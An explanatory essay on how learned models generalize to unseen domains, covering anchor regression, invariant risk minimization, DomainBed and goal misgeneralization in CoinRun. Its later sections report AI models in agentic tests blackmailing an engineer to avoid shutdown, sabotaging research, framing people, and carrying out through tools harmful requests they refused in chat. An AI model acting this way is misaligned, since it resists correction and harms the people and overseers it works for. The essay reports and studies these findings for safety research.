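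$$\mathbb E\big[(r-\bar r)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\bar r^{\,2}\big].$$

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between domains.

The main theorem assumes a linear model in which domains differ only by constants added to the equations. If Σ is the covariance matrix of these shifts across the training domains, the expression above *equals* the highest risk over all shifts v with

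$$vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,\Sigma,$$

meaning that γΣ − vvᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. Only shifts in directions that occurred in training qualify, and γ sets how large they may be. The set of covered targets is therefore known exactly, at least relative to the model.

In one of the paper's examples, a hidden variable H affects both the feature and the label: X = t + H + N₁ and Y = X + 2H + N₂. All three noise variables, including H, have variance 1, and t is −1 in one training domain and 1 in the other. The condition on v becomes t² ≤ γ. The risks are:

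| Predictor | t = 1 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, b = 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression with γ = 5, b = 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient, b = 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In a mixture of the training domains, the mean of X is always between −1 and 1. With γ = 5, the guarantee extends to means up to √5 ≈ 2.24 in either direction, and no other coefficient has a lower worst-case risk over that range.

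The covered set can also include new combinations of the training shifts. Suppose that, of three equally large training hospitals, one is a baseline, one raises a first feature by 1, and one raises a second feature by 1. In any mixture of the three, the average increases in the two features add up to at most 1, so a hospital that raises both by 1 is outside the hull. Anchor regression still covers that hospital if γ is at least 8, but no value of γ makes it cover a shift in a third feature that no training hospital shifted.

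The causal coefficient can have a high risk if the domains in the example shift H instead of X. When H shifts by 3, its risk is 41, because it ignores the direct effect of H on Y. Anchor regression with γ = 5, trained on shifts of −1 and 1 in H, has a risk of about 4.8.

If domains are drawn at random and the features, label and anchor are jointly normal, setting γ = 3.84 minimizes the 95th percentile of the risk across anchor values.

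The model of pure shifts implies that variances and covariances are the same within every domain, so training data can refute it. The painkiller example contradicts the model, because the variance of the dose is 3 in one hospital and 9 in the other. Another check is whether some b makes the average error zero in every training domain. If no b does, the worst-case risk grows without limit as γ increases. Training data cannot show that future shifts will follow the same directions as those in training.

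The risk bound rises gradually when a future shift falls slightly outside the covered range. If the average error is at most m over the covered shifts and an uncovered shift adds s to that error, the bound rises by at most 2ms + s². In the example with γ = 5, m is about 0.64, so an additional shift of 0.1 in Y raises the bound from 4.43 to at most 4.57.

### Learning stable features from raw inputs

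Both methods need features that could plausibly have a stable relation to the label. A single pixel of a photograph doesn't cause the label "cow". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore try to learn suitable features from the raw input. A function Φ computes the features and a final layer w turns them into a prediction. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, solves

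$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_iR_{D_i}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_{D_i}(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every }i.$$

The constraint requires the same final layer to be best in every training domain. Exposure alone satisfies it, because the best coefficient is 1 in both hospitals. Exposure and dose together don't, because the best coefficients are (1/2, 1/2) in one hospital and (1/5, 2/5) in the other. Unlike the test of Peters and colleagues, the constraint allows the amount of noise in Y to differ between domains.

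The problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the squared slope of each domain's risk with respect to w, taken at w = 1. It is zero if w = 1 is the best multiplier in every domain, at least for convex losses.

With only two training hospitals, IRM can't single out exposure. A combined feature aX₁ + bX₂ satisfies the constraint at policy c when

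$$2b^2c^2+2b(a-1)c+a^2+b^2-a=0.$$

The feature (X₂ − X₁)/2 solves this equation for c = 1 and c = 2. Its risks in the two hospitals are 1.5 and 0.5, so its average risk equals that of exposure alone, and the objective does not favor either. In the new hospital, where c = 5, the feature's risk is 3.5. A third training hospital with a different policy would rule out this feature, because a quadratic equation has at most two solutions unless b = 0.

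This agrees with a theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues for linear features. If Φ has rank r and the input has d dimensions, d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains ensure that a feature stable across them is stable in all the domains the model allows. For d = 2 and r = 1, this is three domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical linear form can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training. Sampling error makes this failure more likely.

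A false assumption is harder to detect with IRM than with a test. A constant feature can satisfy the linear constraint, so the optimization always has a solution, and a high training risk may be the only sign that the assumption is false.

A slightly wrong solution can fail badly on a distant target, which limits Arjovsky and colleagues' argument that IRM tolerates slightly false assumptions because a small change in the data changes its solution only slightly. For example, the predictor X₁ + 0.05X₂ has risks of 0.91 and 0.82 in the training hospitals but 41 in a hospital with c = 100. A guarantee for unlimited changes requires a weight of exactly zero on the dose, and estimates from a finite sample are rarely exact. A method that selects features can get a weight of zero by leaving the dose out, while anchor regression avoids the problem by guaranteeing performance only for changes of limited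 size.

### How many domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM for classification with unlimited data from each domain. The label is 1 or −1. Given the label, some features have the same normal distribution in every domain, while the means and variances of d_e other features change between domains. The learner's input is a function of all these features.

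If that function is linear and the domains are sufficiently varied, IRM's best solution ignores the changing features exactly when there are more than d_e training domains. With d_e domains or fewer, some classifier that uses the changing features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training risk than the best classifier that ignores them.

For example, suppose two features have variance 1 and means that change between domains. In the first training domain their means are (2, 0) for label 1 and (−2, 0) for label −1, and in the second they are (0, 2) and (0, −2). The sum of the two features has means 2 and −2 and variance 2 in both domains, so it looks stable. If the labels are balanced, the sum classifies 92% of the training examples correctly, compared with 84% for a truly stable feature with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. In a new domain that reverses the signs of the first domain's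 means, the sum's accuracy is 8%.

In general, the learner needs one direction in which the changing features look stable in every training domain. Each domain adds one equation, and the direction has d_e unknown coordinates, so such a direction exists when there are at most d_e domains with linearly independent means. Images may have thousands of changing features, but datasets rarely have that many domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several related objectives, including the variance form of risk extrapolation.

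### Why more domains may not help a nonlinear model

If the observed input is a nonlinear function of the features, having more training domains than changing features no longer ensures success. Rosenfeld and colleagues place a ball around the changing features' mean for each training domain and label, large enough to contain almost all the examples. They then construct a predictor that uses only the stable features inside the balls and, as ordinary training would, uses all the features everywhere else.

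With 1,000 changing features of variance 1, balls of radius 39 around the training domains' means leave out at most about one training example in 37 trillion, so IRM's penalty is almost zero. If there are five training domains, the target's mean could be 134 units from each of their means, about four times as far as a typical training example is from its own domain's mean. The predictor then behaves like an ordinarily trained one on more than 99.9% of the target's inputs. If the target also reverses the correlations strongly enough, the predictor's error rate on it exceeds 97%.

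This resembles the impossibility argument for unseen inputs, except that the critical inputs are extremely rare in training instead of absent. The theorem proves that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training a neural network would produce it. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in this setting. That seems right for guarantees, but in practice the outcome also depends on which of the allowed predictors training produces.

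### Getting by with fewer domains

IRM requires d_e + 1 domains, but other methods can work with fewer if they use more information about how the features vary.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that the changing features' covariances have a random component in each domain. Their algorithm takes a small group of domains and keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, match across the group. It repeats this with new groups until the number of combinations left equals the number of stable features, which must be supplied in advance. Each round removes a constant fraction of the changing features, so the number of rounds grows like log d_e. A false match in one group is unlikely to recur in the next. Under the same assumption, both IRM and ordinary training can still fail with d_e domains or fewer. In some cases,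 any linear classifier that is accurate enough on all the training domains has an error rate of at least 50% when the changing features' means reverse.

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, reduce the number to two. In the linear model, the covariance of the inputs with label 1 in domain i is

$$\sigma_c^2AA^\top+\sigma_i^2BB^\top,$$

where A describes how the stable features enter the input and B how the changing ones do. Subtracting one domain's covariance from another's cancels the first term and leaves (σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ. The directions in which this difference is zero contain no changing features, so a classifier that uses only these directions is stable. Another version of the method uses class means instead of covariances and benefits from having more classes. For 1,000 changing features, the requirements are:

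| Method | Information used | Domains needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | Best classifier in each domain | 1,001 |
| Subspace recovery, two classes | Class means | 1,001 |
| Subspace recovery, ten classes | Class means | 101 |
| Iterative feature matching | Class covariances with a random component | Order of log 1,000 ≈ 7 |
| Subspace recovery, two classes | Class covariances | 2 |

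According to Wang and colleagues, the two-domain method needs fewer assumptions about the data than IRM does. Both guarantees assume that all the changing features have the same variance within a domain. The two-domain method then requires only that this variance differ between the two domains, which is a weaker condition than the one IRM's guarantee places on the variances. However, the method depends on the shared-variance assumption being right. If the variance of one changing feature stayed the same across domains while its mean changed, the method would treat that feature as stable, and the guarantee would fail for it. This error can be detected in the training data, because the class means would differ between domains along a direction that should be stable, but a feature that changes only in the target domain can't be detected there. *Iterative Feature Matching* also mentions a method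 that needs only a constant number of domains, but describes it as extremely brittle.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Moment Alignment* that causal assumptions are often too restrictive and hard to verify because of unobserved variables. They note that generally no predictor is optimal in all the training domains unless the features are trained or processed to create one. Their bounds compare the derivatives of the domains' losses and hold even without such a predictor. However, they cover only mixtures of the training domains, so they don't replace the causal guarantees. The 2026 bound of Yeom and colleagues extends beyond these mixtures but doesn't use a causal model.

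### Domains related by known transformations

Another way to extend guarantees to new inputs is to assume that each target domain is a transformed version of a training domain. Dwork and colleagues cite two works that take this approach, Shao et al. (2022) and Montasser et al. (2024), and note that both minimize a worst-case risk.

If rotating an image never changes its label, for example, every labelled training image also supplies labelled examples at every other angle. A developer can therefore measure the risk on a rotated domain without collecting any data from it. Suppose the developer tests a finished classifier on 2,000 held-out images from each of three domains, with each image rotated to 360 angles. If a 5% chance of failure is divided among the 1,080 combinations of domain and angle, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that every true error rate is at most 5.0 percentage points above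 its measured value. The bound covers all these rotated domains and their mixtures, even if the original training data contain no rotated images.

Training data can refute the claim that the training domains are rotations of one another. They may also show that a transformation changes labels, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. But they can't show that a future domain will differ only by a rotation. If a share η of the target's examples violates the assumption and the rest follow a covered domain, the error rate is at most η above the bound, so a small share of violating examples adds little error, whatever those examples look like.

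## Measured performance on unseen domains and in AI deployment

Developers can rarely check in advance whether a target domain lies near a mixture of the training domains, or whether a feature will stay stable in it. But they can hold out one domain during training and then measure the error on it, which shows how much methods that rely on these assumptions help in practice.

### The DomainBed comparison

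By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for unseen domains, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions. Its test collection, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, including PACS, with three to six domains each. Two of the datasets have artificial domains. Rotated MNIST contains digits turned by different angles, and Colored MNIST contains the red and green digits described earlier.

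Each test hides one domain and trains on the rest. For every method and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random choices of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. In total they trained 45,900 networks. They used three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. This makes sense if the target resembles those domains.
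- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains additional networks without one of the training domains, tests them on that domain, and picks the settings with the best average result. This makes sense if domains are random draws.
- *Target validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the hidden domain. It serves only as a comparison, because a learner facing an unseen target has no such examples.

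The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the seven datasets for ordinary training on the pooled data and five of the other methods. CORAL, MMD and DANN train networks to produce features with similar distributions across the training domains.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Target validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
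| Worst-case training (group DRO) | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

No method beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the three rules. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. On VLCS, the four collections of photographs that Albuquerque and colleagues used, it reached 77.4%, compared with 75.9% for their method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ordinary training's strong results to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They add that these techniques might also improve some of the competing methods.

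Much of this is compatible with the theory. Worst-case training had the lowest average of all nine methods under the first rule, and on DomainNet, a large dataset with six picture styles, it reached only 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary training. But its guarantee covers mixtures of the training domains, and a hidden picture style is not such a mixture. Invariant risk minimization needs more training domains than there are changing features, and DomainBed never provides more than five. Five is also too few for a useful guarantee based on randomly drawn domains.

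Colored MNIST is an exception, because only colour changes between its domains. With target validation, invariant risk minimization reached 70.2% there and ordinary training 58.5%, but with training-domain validation they were about equal, at 51.8% and 52.0%. When the hidden domain is the one with the colours reversed, a rule based on colour beats the best rule based on shape in both training domains. Choosing the network with the highest training-domain accuracy therefore favours colour, even if some of the 20 networks have learned to use shape. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for unseen domains is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

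The methods' similar scores were low on some datasets. Ordinary training classified only 41.2% of the hidden images correctly on DomainNet and 47.2% on Terra Incognita, whose domains are places where automatic cameras photographed animals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked whether ordinary training was as good as possible or "simply as bad as every other alternative". They also questioned the datasets, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons would probably just label a few cartoons.

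### Explaining why pooled training is hard to beat

Later theoretical work has tried to explain the DomainBed result. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) combines upper bounds on the error of pooled training with lower bounds that apply to every method, and concludes that no method can do much better than pooled training in the settings it studies. Wang, Wu and Zhang (AAAI 2024) attribute the result to the small number of training domains, and prove a lower bound on how many domains any learner needs before its error on a new domain comes close to the best possible.

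The DomainBed result still puzzled theorists in 2026. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives a new lower bound on the target error. It also proves that, under some conditions, minimizing the average loss over the training domains achieves the best possible error rate up to a logarithmic factor. The learner doesn't need to know or estimate the distance between the training domains and the target.

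A simple example shows how an average can be optimal without such estimates. Suppose average blood pressure varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 units, and patients within a hospital vary with a standard deviation of 20. A learner measures 100 patients at each of five hospitals and wants to predict the average at a sixth. Predicting the overall average gives an expected squared error of

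$$16+\frac{16}{5}+\frac{400}{500}=20.$$

The first term comes from the sixth hospital's own deviation, which the learner can't predict. The second comes from having only five hospitals and the third from having only 500 patients. If both kinds of variation are normal, no other method has a lower worst-case error over all possible national averages. The learner can compute the overall average without knowing either standard deviation. Unlimited data from the same five hospitals would lower the error only from 20 to 19.2.

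A nearly optimal error rate therefore doesn't imply a low error. It also can't explain why the averages in DomainBed mostly differ by only one or two points, because one method could have half the error of another and still have the same rate up to a logarithmic factor. The rate concerns the worst case in a class of problems, so a method that relies on a correct assumption can still do better on a particular dataset, as invariant risk minimization did on Colored MNIST with target validation. The ICML paper also derives a no-free-lunch theorem from its results. The theorems make it less surprising that elaborate methods gained so little, but they don't show that every future method must fail on these datasets.

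### When more training data raises the target error

Collecting more data is a common response to a high error rate. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also helps on unseen domains. In most of their experiments, they trained a network on gradually increasing numbers of images from two domains and measured its error on a third.

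| Training domains | Target | Target error as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and cats, upright and turned by 60° | Turned by 30° | Fell |
| The same | Turned much further, such as by 135° | Did not fall steadily, and stayed fairly high |
| Birds and cats, sharp and slightly blurred | Extremely blurred | Did not fall steadily |
| Digits, upright and turned by 30° | Turned by 15° to 60° | Fell, but levelled off higher for larger angles |
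| PACS paintings and sketches | Cartoons | Fell quickly |
| Images from CIFAR-10 only | ImageNet images of the same classes | Fell steadily |

In some cases, the error fell and then rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the network learns patterns specific to the training rotations or blur levels. Such an effect can be large. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues' ordinarily trained network did much worse than random guessing on the reversed colours.

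Tuning the settings on the training domains did not change these trends. Random crops and flips raised the target error when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many. Pretraining on other images lowered the error sharply at first, but for images rotated by 135° the error still rose as the training set grew.

To explain the results, Zhang and colleagues redefine "out-of-distribution" data as data outside the convex hull of the training domains. Let γ again be the divergence between the target and the nearest mixture, and κ the largest divergence between two training domains. Their theorem bounds the target risk by the weighted average of the training risks, plus the labelling term from Albuquerque and colleagues' bound, plus

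$$2\kappa\ \text{ inside the hull},\qquad \gamma+\kappa\ \text{ outside it}.$$

Inside the hull, the paper's bound is looser than the earlier one by Albuquerque and colleagues, because γ is zero there and the earlier bound adds only κ. The paper incorrectly describes its bound as tighter.

The formal definition is stricter than "outside the hull" because it requires the target to be farther than κ from every mixture. If some classifier in the class can perfectly tell two training domains apart, κ reaches its maximum of 2. No target can be farther away than that, so even images of random noise would count as in-distribution.

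The rotation experiments don't test the hull either. A mixture of upright images and images turned by 60° contains no images turned by 30°, so the 30° target is outside the hull, yet the error on it fell as the training set grew. The network presumably did well because images turned by 30° look similar enough to the training images, which the bound doesn't account for. The bound also has no term for sample size. More training data can affect it only through the training risks, so it allows the target error to rise but doesn't explain why it did.

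Zhang and colleagues also tried training on only part of the data, selecting the examples in each batch either at random or with reinforcement learning that favored examples whose features differed most from one another. Compared with training on everything, both methods had a higher target error when there were few training images and a lower one when there were many. They suggest that selection expands the hull, but a subset can't contain any input that the full dataset lacked. Since random selection also helped, it's unclear how much of the gain came from diversity.

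### Familiar requests in new proportions

For a deployed AI system, the mixture results apply when only the proportions of familiar uses change. If an assistant gives unsafe answers to at most 0.5% of each familiar kind of request, changing the mix of those requests cannot raise the overall rate above 0.5%. But if the developer lets the assistant send emails or make payments, and the training domains included no such actions, the 0.5% figure does not bound how often the assistant will misuse those abilities.

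A change that looks tiny to a person can also take a system outside its training domains. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. They trained an agent on many randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

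Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal. In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward, so this is the two-labellings problem from the impossibility argument. To find out what the agent had learned, they also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

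*CoinRun* (2023) reports figures for a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, but mostly by accident, because the coin was often in the agent's path. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the paper suggests that the difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the agent's success rate could therefore have missed that it was not looking for the coin.

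### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and raising the percentage reduced them further.

The 1/w rule from the section on mixtures guarantees much less. With a share of 2%, the failure rate on levels with a moved coin could be up to 50 times the overall failure rate in training. An agent that misses the coin in 41% of those levels, like the one in *CoinRun*, would add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But the rule gives only an upper limit, and the failure rate after training was far below it, probably because an agent that can reliably reach the end of a level can still gain the most reward on levels with a moved coin.

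The amount of training variety an agent needs differs from case to case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere in a level. No theorem in the earlier sections would have guaranteed this, because no training level had a coin near the start. But in a maze task where the agent was trained to find cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

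Sometimes the training data don't even favour one goal over another. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards fit either choice, so the result depended on which feature was easier for the network to learn.

### Safety training in chat and behaviour with tools

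Language models have undergone a similar change of setting. Developers trained them to refuse harmful requests in conversation, and later gave them *tools*, programs that a model can call to read files or send messages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. This kind of training had been enough for earlier models that people mainly used for chat. But when tested in fictional scenarios where they acted on their own, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

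Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in the safety training. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on patterns from its general training text, including patterns from stories about AIs that misbehave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They then tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

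| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios similar to the tests | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason more about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same chats, without a final step that improves the responses | 19% |

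The distance between training and test inputs doesn't determine these results. The advice chats worked far better than the 10,000 examples, even though they were much less like the tests because the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no tools to act with. The second and third rows involve the same kind of scenario and the same correct decision, so the bounds based on input distributions and error rates would hardly distinguish them. The reasons given in the responses seem to have made most of the difference.

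Training on scenarios close to the tests also had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. After a developer trains a model on near-copies of a test, the model's result on that test is a poor estimate of its risk in other domains.

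More varied training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took existing chat-based safety exercises and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions, leaving the user's request unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, but the rate of misbehaviour in the tests still fell somewhat faster during training. As in CoinRun, the added variety was in something that should not affect the right behaviour.

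### Gaps that remained in 2026

Three other studies from 2026 found large differences between what models write and what they do with tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found that all six sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool. There were still 219 such cases when the instructions stressed safety.

Yu and Carroll (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, isolated the effect of tools by keeping the prompts and rules the same. They generated 1,500 scenarios about financial transactions. Both models they tested followed the rules perfectly when they could only write text, but with tools, violation rates were as high as 85%. If a model commits no violations in 1,500 independent text scenarios, we can be 95% confident that its true rate in such scenarios is below 0.2%. The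 85% rate with tools is more than 400 times that bound, so a precise measurement of risk in one domain would have greatly underestimated the risk in the other.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, a model's behaviour with tools was inconsistent with its refusals in chat for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused. The study examined a possible cause inside the models and found that, in four of the five, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal corrected only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five models, mostly by preventing the action rather than making it safe.

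### Safety training that carried over

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into OpenAI's usual kind of training. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and harmful behaviour by agents, the resulting model did better than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computation. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour outside health, and training without health or science conversations still improved health results.

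Researchers built and chose the 53 benchmarks, and several measure similar things, so they are not independent random draws from all the settings in which people might use the model. If they were, Hoeffding's inequality would imply, at 95% confidence, that this training helps in at least 66% of settings. The figure also counts only how often the model improved, and a model can improve in a setting but still behave badly there.

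*SIGMA* (2026) tests the step from chat to action more directly. The method trains a model only on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, and it improved safety in tasks where the model acts over many turns. The improvement depended on what the training rewarded. When the model was rewarded only for meeting a checklist for each example, and not for following a general description of good behaviour, it did less harm in one test of agents but did not improve in another.

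Anthropic reports a similar improvement from teaching a model about its intended values before fine-tuning it on simple conversations. A small experiment with this method illustrates the two-labellings problem. Two models first read documents that described different values. Both then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, which didn't determine what they should prefer on other subjects. When asked about unrelated subjects such as art and transport, each model tended to follow the values in its own documents.

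Training on documents doesn't always have such an effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compares three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. In chat tests less similar to the documents, the first two versions did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests of agents, all three had about the same average score.

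The favourable and unfavourable studies mostly make different comparisons. The tests of tool use compare one model's behaviour in chat and with tools, while the training studies compare two models in the same setting. Better training could halve the rate of violations with tools and still leave it far above the rate in chat. Chat results alone would therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use, even if its developer has used one of the better training methods. Kutasov and colleagues report a misbehaviour rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in their agentic tests, but they say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations that the tests don't include.

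### Which changes count as a new domain

CoinRun fits the definition of a domain exactly if each whole level counts as one example. The training and test levels come from two known distributions, and the loss is 1 if the agent misses the coin, so the averaging identity and the 1/w rule hold as stated. They wouldn't hold if each example were a single screen, because the agent's moves affect which screens it sees. An agent that always runs right and one that looks for the coin see different screens in the same level, so there is no fixed distribution of screens on which to compare them.

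The same applies to an AI agent working through a long task. If each example is a whole task, including its starting files, user and available tools, then a new blend of familiar tasks is exactly a mixture. The bound holds even if users change the proportions of tasks in response to the agent's behaviour, because it covers every set of mixture weights.

It is less clear whether adding a tool creates a new domain, because that depends on what counts as the input. If the list of tools is part of the input, chats without tools and tasks with tools are two domains that share no inputs, and good behaviour in one guarantees nothing about behaviour in the other. If only the user's words count, Yu and Carroll's two settings have the same inputs and differ in what the system does with them. Calling that a new domain is only an analogy, and the bounds don't apply to the comparison because they assume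 one fixed predictor.

Higher stakes increase the loss from each error without changing the domain. Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in 0.1% of payment requests. If it only drafts payments for a clerk to check, a mistake might cost a dollar of the clerk's time. If it sends the money itself, a mistake might cost a thousand dollars. The requests and the error rate are the same in both cases, but the expected loss per request rises from a tenth of a cent to a dollar.
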